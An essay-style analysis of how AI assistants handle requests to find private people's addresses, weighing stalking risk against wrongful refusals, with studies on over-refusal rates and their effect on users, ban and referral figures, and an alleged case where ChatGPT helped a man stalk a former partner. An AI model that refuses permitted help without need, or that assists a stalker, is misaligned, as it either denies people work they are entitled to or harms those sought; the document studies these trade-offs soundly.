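When one assistant refuses a request, some people try another. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who use chatbots for mental health support. One participant turned to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her. Someone looking for an address could do the same, since assistants differ in which personal details they give out.

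A refused searcher could also go to a data broker, a company that compiles and sells personal records. Liam Youens used one to find Amy Boyer. But one user's switch between chatbots is very weak evidence of how many refused searchers would pay a broker, so that number remains a guess.

How much a refusal harms honest searchers and protects the person sought depends on how many refused searchers find the address elsewhere. If nearly all do, honest searchers lose only some time and a fee, but the person sought gains little protection, since a stalker can pay the same fee. If few do, honest searchers lose more and the person sought is better protected. The worst possibility is that honest searchers give up while stalkers carry on, which is plausible because stalkers are by definition persistent.

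### How people react when an assistant misreads them

The interviews by Tang and colleagues are also useful evidence on how suspicion feels, although they concern mental health rather than person-finding. In August 2025, the researchers surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States. Thirteen of the users had been refused while seeking support. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals.

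Some users felt that the chatbot had accused them of something. One woman said she felt ashamed when it told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. A man remarked that one drink now makes him more tired than several did when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He no longer felt that it was on his side and became unsure what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot said it couldn't break curses for her. She found such replies insulting.

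One man felt at the time that he was losing a friend, but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. The survey ratings were milder than the interviews. On a seven-point scale from "extremely harmful" to "extremely helpful", users rated example refusals 3.64 on average, and professionals rated them 4.07. Both are close to the midpoint, even though the examples came from news reports and Reddit discussions that were mostly negative. With so few participants, the gap between users and professionals could easily be due to chance.

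Applying these findings to person-finding requires an inference. Some of the users interviewed saw the chatbot as a friend. A process server probably doesn't, but an adoptee who has spent weeks telling an assistant about her family is more like those users. An accusation of stalking is also more serious than an unwanted medical disclaimer, and it could be especially painful for a survivor whom the police have already mistaken for the abuser. The effect could therefore be milder or stronger than in the interviews, depending on the searcher.

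The harm from a wrong refusal probably also depends on its wording. A user who reads "I'm worried about why you want to find her" learns that she is under suspicion, whereas there is no accusation in "I don't give out private people's home addresses."

### Do some people meet more refusals than others?

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured whether mentioning a kind of person makes language models refuse harmless tasks. Its persona prompts asked how such a person would answer, for example whether a Black person would think that one sentence contradicts another. The other two tasks were rating how polite or how offensive a text is. The study tested 15 personas, which differed in gender, race, religion or disability, on 16 small and medium-sized open models. Each model received about 127,000 prompts in nine wordings.

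The model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On the offensiveness task, one model never refused and another refused 87% of the time. Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for the Black persona and 4.2% for the able-bodied persona. The White persona had the second-highest rate, at 12.3%, so refusal rates don't simply track which groups face discrimination. The persona's effect also depended on the model. With the Black persona, the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models refused 47.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for Google's Gemma 2 models.

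These rates are approximate because the researchers identified refusals by a reply's opening words, including "no,", which can also begin an ordinary answer. A bigger limitation for person-finding is that the persona was part of the task, whereas adoptees and survivors describe themselves. The models are also older and smaller than those behind today's main assistants.

If the ranking nevertheless holds for person-finding, a searcher's chance of a refusal depends more on which assistant she uses than on her race or religion. This would favour people who know that another assistant may answer differently. The type of search could also matter a lot, since a survivor's question about a violent man is more sensitive than a question about a school friend. Even if an assistant refused every group equally often, a refusal would harm a survivor more than it would harm a process server.

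### From a flag to a ban or the police

A flag can lead to a human reading the conversation. OpenAI says its reviewers work in secure systems, have limited access to user information, and are bound by confidentiality. Even so, a stranger may read about an adoptee's secret birth or the town where a survivor is hiding, and the adoptee or survivor may never find out.

If the reviewer agrees with the flag, the company may ban the user. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026. These figures cover bans for every reason and don't count stalking separately. Other reasons include creating an account from an unsupported location, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

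The figures don't show how many bans were wrong. About 10.6% of appeals succeeded, but the overturned bans make up only 0.4% of all bans. About 42,000 bans were wrong if everyone with a good case appealed and won, and about 1.2 million if the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true number is probably between the two, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

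A user whom Anthropic has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in and export her data, so an adoptee wouldn't have to lose months of work on a family tree. She can also appeal through a form while logged in to the banned account. But to win the appeal, she may have to convince a reviewer with an explanation that a stalker could also give.

The most serious step is a referral to the police. OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm, assesses the risk using structured criteria and consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. It keeps its referral criteria flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method and a time. Flexible criteria make it easier to catch vague threats but leave more to the reviewer's judgement.

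OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement seem to have become much more common. The company made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, puts the annual number at about 15 to 30 a year earlier. If both figures count the same thing, the annual rate has risen more than 25-fold. Neither figure shows how many referrals concerned stalking or were mistaken.

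A flag can lead to an arrest, as it did in a Florida case, though that case concerned an alleged threat, not a search for a person. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 26 September 2026 a woman allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. The next day, she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring led to a human review, and the reviewers reported her to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and court records list a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary".

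Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* also describes a case in which Anthropic told police that a user had threatened its chief executive in a chat. The police didn't arrest the user, but that doesn't prove the report was a mistake.

A person-finding request without a threat is unlikely to lead to a police visit, but the consequences could be serious if it did. According to Mint, OpenAI has warned that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. A survivor might have more to fear, particularly if officers have believed her abuser before.

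### When a stalker gets through

If a detector misses a stalker, the person harmed may never have used the assistant. Stalking victims often change their phone numbers, routines, jobs or homes, and many suffer anxiety, depression or symptoms of post-traumatic stress. A few stalkers kill, as Youens did. Coupland and colleagues found that many offenders stalk again, so the danger can last for years.

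In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports her claim that he used it to write clinical-looking reports portraying her as disturbed and dangerous, which he sent to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. Futurism reports that she also alleges he later threatened her and her family, and that she considered ending her life to protect them.

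The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a legal blog, quotes her court filing at length. In her most important allegation about detection, she says OpenAI's safety systems flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and banned him. According to the filing, the company upheld the ban on appeal but reversed its decision the next day, restored his access and apologised to him.

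Doe says she then reported him to OpenAI as her stalker in November 2025. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company responds to such outside reports. She alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised action and did nothing. In January 2026, police arrested the man on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat and assault with a deadly weapon. The criminal court found him unfit to stand trial but later ordered his release because the state had been slow to move him to a mental health facility.

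Doe then asked for an emergency order, and a court told OpenAI to cut off his access for three weeks. OpenAI said it was reviewing her filing and had suspended the relevant accounts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) sets out her argument that the company was negligent, partly because it failed to warn her. Her argument raises a question for AI companies much like the one the New Hampshire court answered for information brokers in the Boyer case.

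If Doe's account is right, the software raised an alarm and human reviewers wrongly dismissed it. But reviewers' power to overturn bans also protects people the software wrongly flags, so a company can't simply remove it. The reviewers' job is also hard. One conversation title that Doe cites, "Fetal suffocation calculation", sounds like a plan to kill, but The Volokh Conspiracy guesses that it refers to the man's theories about sleep apnoea in pregnancy. The blog also questions whether a court should cut off someone who isn't a party to the case and so can't defend his own right to speak.

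A better detector for person-finding requests might not have helped Doe. The man already knew her, and most of the harm she describes came from what ChatGPT allegedly wrote for him rather than from an address it found.

In another case, OpenAI's alarm was right. NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend* reports that the company alerted the FBI to a Florida man's conversations. According to investigators, he described waiting outside his former girlfriend's gym with flowers and shooting her if she wouldn't take him back. They said he contacted her from app-generated numbers after she blocked him. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges, and a judge gave him eight years' probation without entering a conviction.

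Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but without the flag, deputies might not have checked on her or arrested him. His messages contained explicit plans to kill, a much clearer sign of danger than anything in an ordinary search for an address.

### Why the losses are hard to compare

In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, the detector wrongly flagged about 1,200 legitimate requesters and missed 9 of the 100 stalkers. If each flag led to a refusal, most of the 1,200 would lose some time or feel insulted, and a few would lose something they could never get back. Many stalkers already know where the victim lives, so most of the nine might do no more harm than they would have without the assistant, but one might use the address to kill their victim.

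Refused requesters can also do more about an error than the people they are looking for. A requester usually knows about the refusal and can explain, appeal or look elsewhere, while the person sought doesn't know that anyone is asking and so can't object before the assistant answers. This is a good reason to accept more than one false alarm for each stalker caught, though it doesn't determine how many.

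Survivors of domestic violence can be hurt both when an assistant wrongly helps and when it wrongly refuses. If it gives a violent man his former wife's address, he may go there. But she may need its help to find him so that a protection order can be served, and a refusal may leave the order unserved. Making the assistant stricter with everyone would reduce the first risk and increase the second.

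Companies may also hear much more about missed threats than about wrong refusals. Doe has sued OpenAI, and Mint reports seven lawsuits by families of the victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Months before eight people died, OpenAI had decided not to tell the police about the alleged attacker's messages. An adoptee who gives up after a refusal is unlikely to sue, and the company may never learn that her birth mother died before they could meet.

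## What can an assistant do other than refuse or hand over an address?

A company has to decide when its assistant should refuse, even though nobody can measure exactly how much harm wrongful refusals and missed stalkers cause. A simple formula shows what that decision depends on and why it often makes sense to withhold the address and offer something else.

### When is a refusal worth its cost?

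Let p be the probability that the requester is a stalker, given everything in the conversation. C is the cost of a wrongful refusal, H is the harm if a stalker succeeds, and a is the chance that a refusal prevents that harm. A refusal is wrongful only if the requester is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C. The harm it can be expected to prevent is p·a·H. Refusing is worthwhile when the second amount is larger than the first, which is the same as:

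p > C / (C + a·H)

Suppose a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm and a successful stalker does 1,000 (both numbers are invented). If refusing a stalker always prevents the harm, a is 1 and the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If it prevents the harm only one time in twenty, a is 0.05 and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

The table applies these numbers to two groups of 1,000 requesters. The first is a random group in which 1 in 1,000 is a stalker. The second is a group flagged by a detector with 7% precision, as in the earlier example.

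| Group of 1,000 | Stalkers | Cost of refusing everyone | Harm prevented if a = 1 | Harm prevented if a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requesters | 1 | 999 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Flagged requesters | 70 | 930 | 70,000 | 3,500 |

Refusing can be justified even when most alarms are wrong. In the second group, 93% of the alarms are wrong, but refusing still prevents more harm than it causes at either value of a. However, a risk of helping a murderer does not always justify a refusal. If a is 0.05, refusing the random group does about twenty times as much harm as it prevents.

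These results depend heavily on the invented numbers. If a successful stalker did 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, the threshold at a = 0.05 would be 17%, and even the flagged requesters should get help. The formula also adds up different people's losses, and one can reasonably object that no number of wasted afternoons is as bad as a death.

The value of a refusal depends mostly on what a stalker can find without the assistant. Many American people-search sites sell home addresses for a few dollars or less, according to Sherman, and rarely check buyers seriously. If a woman's address is on such a site, a refusal may only delay her stalker by a few minutes. If she has moved in secret and removed her name from the sites, the assistant may be his best chance of finding her, since it can combine scattered details that no site has put together. So a refusal protects people much more if they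 are hard to find. An assistant that judged the value of a refusal by how quickly its own search succeeded would be most cautious about these people.

C also depends on what the assistant offers instead. If an adoptee who gets help with a letter through a tracing service loses a fifth as much as one who gets a flat refusal, C is 0.2, and the threshold at a = 0.05 falls from 2% to 0.4%. With the same invented harm and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, withholding addresses from everyone while offering this help is worthwhile if it prevents at least a fifth of the harm, whereas a flat refusal for everyone would have to prevent almost all of it.

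### One reply for everyone who sends the same message

An assistant can't tell apart two people who send the same words, so the company has to choose one reply for everyone who might send a given message, and p becomes the share of stalkers among those people. "Where does Susan Keller live now?" might come from a housemate, a creditor or a man she left. The share of stalkers is larger among people who would send "She's blocked me everywhere, where does she live now?"

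If stalkers learn which story reliably gets them an address, more of the people telling it will be stalkers, so the company has to consider who would send the message once the policy is known.

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to political persuasion in its Model Spec of October 2025. In one example, a man gives his age, mentions his two daughters and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant may offer general arguments but shouldn't tailor them to him, because then anyone could get tailored persuasion by posing as the person they want to manipulate. The same problem arises when the survivor asks for every page linking her name to her address, since her former husband could send the same request.

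Companies can set fixed rules for requests to find someone or leave them to the assistant's judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, and that specific rules make its answers to similar prompts more consistent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its assistant should behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but says rules make most sense when errors are very serious, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation.

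Giving out private people's home addresses seems to meet all three conditions. A mistake can be fatal, the requester's purpose is often unclear from the text, and a stalker has a strong reason to lie. So a fixed rule against giving out home addresses is easier to defend than one against helping with the search at all.

Rules also have drawbacks. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and they worry about rules that a model follows even when they don't help the user. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation. They fear that a model trained on it might learn to prioritize protecting itself over helping the user. A rule to send every searcher to the police could have the same effect, and the referral would be bad advice for a survivor whom the police have already mistaken for the abuser.

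### Explaining the procedure without finding anyone

An assistant can explain how to order an original birth certificate, what a court expects in a diligent search, or how to ask a sheriff to serve papers, all without learning the name of the person sought. This is a large part of what many adoptees and litigants need. Such explanations give a stalker little help if an official later checks the application or keeps the address private.

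An assistant can also explain too much. After Gemini and ChatGPT declined to give Sherman "someone's home address", he asked each where else he could find one. Gemini named four people-search sites and listed tax, voter and court records. ChatGPT described similar sources but didn't name any sites until he asked for the top ten. Both added warnings about harassment. A stalker could have gone from the refusal to a site selling the address within a message or two.

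Sherman acknowledges that an ordinary search engine would also lead someone to these sites, so the explanations may add little harm. Still, he prefers ChatGPT's first answer because it left the user with one more step. That step could stop an elderly man looking for an army friend, but probably not a determined stalker.

An assistant could explain to everyone the procedures that go through an intermediary, and be more sparing with those that give the requester an address directly. An adoption agency, for example, can ask a birth mother before it passes anything on, while a people-search site only requires payment. This approach helps adoptees much more than people looking for old friends, who seldom have an agency to turn to. A university's alumni office may be willing to forward a letter, but that doesn't help a man who met his friend on a building site.

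### Passing on a message instead of an address

In mediated contact, an intermediary passes on a message without revealing where the person sought lives. There are several ways to arrange this:

- **Adoption contact registers** record whether each side wants contact and can put them in touch if both do.
- **Tracing services** look for the person, ask whether they want contact and give the answer to the requester.
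- **Letter forwarding** lets an organisation that already has the address send on a letter. American motor vehicle departments may do something similar with requests for a driver's record.

An assistant can suggest the right service, help with the application and draft the letter. It doesn't have to judge whether the requester is honest, because the person sought will decide whether to reply and knows things about the requester that no detector can learn from the text.

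Mediated contact often fails for ordinary reasons. A register doesn't help if the mother never signed up, and a letter to an old address may not arrive. In Ireland's 2024 figures, more than a third of reachable birth mothers didn't respond to the tracing service. An adoptee whose mother is elderly may not have time to wait for a caseworker.

Mediated contact can do harm even if the address stays secret. A woman who has fled from her husband may be terrified to receive a letter from him, because she learns from it that he is still looking and has found someone who can reach her. A careful intermediary would therefore ask her before passing on his message and, if she said no, wouldn't tell him whether it had found her. Simple letter forwarding has neither safeguard. Mediated contact also doesn't help someone who has to serve court papers, or a survivor who wants to stay away from her abuser.

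When police find a missing adult safe, they commonly tell the family but don't say where the person is unless that person agrees. Charities that search for missing people also generally let the person decide whether to share their location. If a user is worried about a cousin who has vanished, an assistant can explain how to report her missing and what the family is likely to hear.

This protects the cousin's address, but an abuser who files a false report may still learn that his wife is alive and that the police have spoken to her. She may also have an officer come to her door. The protection depends on the officer keeping the address secret. An honest family may never find out why the cousin left.

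### Giving verified professionals more

A process server or licensed investigator needs an actual address, so mediated contact isn't enough. An AI company could verify these professionals once and then give them more help than it gives ordinary users.

In other fields, AI companies already verify some users instead of giving everyone the same model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes two levels of access to its Daybreak cybersecurity service for approved defenders, for use in explicitly authorised work. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, describes a life sciences model for which both the organisation and its individual users need approval. Neither programme covers person-finding.

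The company could check the licence or employer of a professional who searches for people, and ask for a case number with each search. It could also record who searched for whom and why, as American law requires of most people who pass on information from driver records. Someone could still misuse a search once, but the record would make doing it again riskier.

The main weakness of this approach is that the danger can come from a professional's client, as in the Amy Boyer case, where the subcontractor could have passed a credentials check. The company would therefore have to require professionals to check their own clients, and a determined stalker might still deceive them with a plausible story. A licence also doesn't prevent an investigator from looking up his own ex-wife.

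Verification also leaves out legitimate searchers without a licence, such as a man serving papers for his sister or a freelance journalist. If a company accepted court papers as proof that someone is a survivor, it could help men like Felix, the abusive husband described earlier.

### Limiting what the answer contains

An assistant can also give only the contact details that belong to a person's public role. OpenAI's Model Spec takes this approach in its mayor example, and it also has the assistant list contact details for local estate agents, who want the public to reach them. In another example, a user who wants to approach a company called Acme about a partnership asks for every employee's email, home address, phone number, social security number and credit card details. The assistant should refuse to share the private details and suggest a better way to start the conversation.

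Giving work contact details works well for mayors and estate agents, but a private person's workplace isn't a safe substitute for their home address. Youens killed Boyer outside her workplace. A general switchboard or office e-mail address is safer than the street address of a small shop where the person works alone, although it still reveals the employer. Many of the people adoptees look for have retired, so there may be no workplace to contact.

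In September 2025, OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to "safe completion". The assistant should judge mainly what its answer contains, rather than who is asking, and help as much as is safe. For example, if a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, the assistant declines to give instructions but can discuss how engineers approach remote activation in harmless products.

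For a person-finding request, a safe completion might explain how alumni offices forward letters and help write one, but leave out the friend's address. This avoids one kind of false positive, because the assistant can give everyone the same useful answer without deciding that anyone is a stalker. The rule against giving out addresses may still keep the requester from getting what she needs, even though the assistant hasn't misjudged her.

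The method is harder to apply to people than to weapons. Bomb instructions are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but most people who want a woman's new surname can have it without putting her at risk, and she is in danger only if one particular man learns it. Answers that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. If the assistant gives a surname in one message, a town in the next and an employer after that, it may have located someone without stating an address. So the assistant has to consider what the user will know after the whole conversation.

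Intent still matters under safe completion. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, an assistant should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre for a user who asks, but refuse if the user adds that he wants to buy enough explosives to build it. By the same logic, an assistant could explain tracing services to most people but refuse a man who has just said that he wants to frighten his ex-wife.

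### Should an assistant ask why?

An assistant could ask why the user wants the address, as a person at an information desk probably would, but OpenAI restricts such questions. Under its October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should normally assume good intentions and help if the user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids the answer. It should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse. In the spec's example about a bomb, asking whether the user really plans to build one counts as a violation.

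The rule makes little difference for private addresses, because OpenAI's privacy rule forbids giving them out whatever the user's reason. Its policy on restricted content, which includes sensitive personal data, also has no exception for a good cause. So asking a process server about the case wouldn't allow the assistant to give out the address. The first rule matters more for details such as a married name or an employer, because whether these count as private depends partly on context, including the user's purpose.

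The 2025 wording of the rule about asking is good evidence of OpenAI's reasoning at that time, but it may not be the current rule. Releasebot reproduces OpenAI's announcement of a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganised the Model Spec around five values and adjusted some default behaviour. Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's notes on the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026 mention the rule.

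There are good arguments for asking requesters why they want to find someone. A truthful answer lets the assistant direct an adoptee to a register and a survivor to an advocate. A false answer can be useful later because it shows that the requester chose to deceive. Some stalkers may leave when they have to write down a reason, or give one that doesn't fit their other questions.

The main argument against asking users why they want to find someone is that a prepared liar passes easily. Honest people can also do badly. A survivor may not want to tell a company that her husband beat her, an adoptee may not want to write about a secret birth, and someone with poor English may sound evasive.

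Suppose 10,000 people look for someone, including 10 stalkers, and the assistant helps only those who give a good reason. About 500 of the legitimate requesters (5%) give up or explain themselves badly, and 3 of the 10 stalkers fail to produce a good story. With the harm values used earlier, asking for a reason does 500 units of harm. It prevents 3,000 units if a is 1, but only 150 if a is 0.05. These numbers are invented too, but they show that asking can do more harm than good even though it stops some stalkers.

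Much of the dispute goes away if we distinguish asking about a user's purpose to give better advice from asking to decide whether to reveal private information. In the mayor example, the user's purpose affects only which official channel the assistant suggests. Users who would rather not explain miss out only on some tailored advice, and lying just gets them advice that doesn't fit their real purpose. When the answer determines whether the assistant reveals something private, a liar has much more to gain.

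The difference isn't always clear in practice. At the end of its answer to Sherman, ChatGPT offered to help determine "whether your reason is appropriate and legal". This could be useful to a creditor who is unsure of the law, but a nervous user could easily take it as a test she has to pass.

### Four requesters, one policy

A company could combine these responses into a graded policy. One hypothetical version has four rules:

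- Anyone can get an explanation of official procedures, help with a form or letter, and help reading documents they supply themselves.
- In an ordinary chat, nobody gets a private person's home address, live location or daily routine.
- Verified professionals can get an address for a particular case, and the company records each search.
- If a requester has ignored a refusal of contact, is under a no-contact order, wants to track someone secretly or makes a threat, the assistant stops helping to find or contact that person, except through a lawyer or a court.

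The table shows how this would affect four people.

| Requester | Gets at once | Has to wait or go without | What a stalker could get with the same story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoptee | Register details, help with her DNA matches and obituaries, a draft letter | Her mother's address | Possibly the woman's new surname and relatives |
| Process server | The court's rules and search checklist | The address, until the company verifies him | Nothing private, unless he deceives a verified firm |
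| Survivor | Help with the forms, custody alerts, details of an advocate | Her abuser's address and routine | Advice on applying for an order |
| Rejected ex-partner | How to reach her through a lawyer or court | All other help in finding or contacting her | Whatever the adoptee gets, if he hides the rejection |

The adoptee does fairly well. She has her birth certificate and can find the grandfather's obituary herself, and the assistant can help her work out which of the three daughters is probably her mother. A stalker could also paste in an obituary, learn a new surname and then buy the address from a people-search site. OpenAI lets its assistant work on documents that users supply because the users already have the information, so transforming it adds little risk. This holds for copying phone numbers from a directory, but it is less convincing when the assistant combines several documents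 into a conclusion the user hadn't reached. The policy is therefore weakest when the assistant helps a user work out a new surname. A stricter company could refuse to work out names for anyone, but that would make searching considerably harder for adoptees.

The process server loses some time until the company verifies him, but then he can work much as he does with a paid database. The man serving papers for his sister is never verified, so he has to follow the court's checklist himself or pay someone.

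Refusal harms survivors most, but the assistant has to choose one reply for everyone who claims to be a survivor. Suppose 10% of them are abusers looking for women who have moved in secret. If refusing a survivor does 50 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold at a = 0.05 rises to 50%, which would favor giving out the address. But refusing these abusers may well prevent the harm, so a could be close to 1, and the threshold would be only about 5%. The assistant should then withhold the address from everyone who makes this claim, even though 90% are telling the truth.

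A company could reduce her loss by letting sheriffs or advocates use verified access on her behalf. The deputy would get the abuser's address and serve the order, and she wouldn't have to search for him. If an abuser such as Felix used the same route against his wife, the deputy would learn her address but Felix wouldn't, as long as nobody printed it on the proof of service. No such arrangement appears to exist yet.

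She may also want to know which places to avoid. An assistant could tell her whether he lives in a certain part of town without giving the address, but each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possible addresses, so about twenty answers are enough to pick out one address among a million. The company would have to limit such questions across all of a user's conversations, and a stalker could still get around the limit by opening several accounts.

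The rejected ex-partner gets the least help if he admits that he was blocked. He may have a good reason to contact her, such as a divorce or a debt, and he can still do so through a lawyer or a court. If he says that they lost touch, he gets the same help as any old friend. That help doesn't include an address, but he could still buy one elsewhere.

### Saying no without an accusation

The refusals Sherman received varied a lot in their wording. Claude explained that giving out a home address would share private information without the person's consent, which doesn't blame the user. Meta AI's reply didn't accuse the user either, but it was unhelpful because it only said that it couldn't help and suggested changing the subject. Gemini went on to suggest professional directories, but after the second question it also warned that using an address to stalk someone is illegal. A process server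 would probably ignore the warning, but a survivor might feel that the assistant suspected her.

In a better refusal, the assistant briefly states the limit and then offers the help it can give. It might tell an adoptee, "I don't give out private people's home addresses. A tracing service may be able to contact her for you, and I can help you write the letter."

The reason the assistant gives for refusing also has to be true. If it gives addresses to some users but refuses this one because a detector flagged the request, it shouldn't claim that it never gives them to anyone. It could say, "I can't help find her from what I have here", and offer the alternatives. If the user has mentioned that she refused contact, the assistant can say, "You said she asked you not to contact her, so I won't help you reach her." He may not like this, but the assistant is relying on what he said and not guessing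 at his motives.

Some mistakes can be corrected in the chat. A survivor who wrote that there is a restraining order between her and her husband can explain that it protects her and binds him. The assistant should not treat this correction as suspicious, and should then offer her the same help as any other survivor. Since the policy is not to release his address in either case, someone who lies about the order gains little.

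Other cases need human review. The company could put a button for requesting it next to the refusal, with a stated time for an answer, since a survivor may have only a few days to get an order served. The reviewer should read the conversation before seeing the detector's score, to avoid just agreeing with it. If the refusal was a mistake, the reviewer could restore the help that the policy allows or refer the requester to a verified service, but shouldn't send her the address. The company could also count how many refusals its reviewers overturn, though that count would leave out everyone who gave up without asking for a review.
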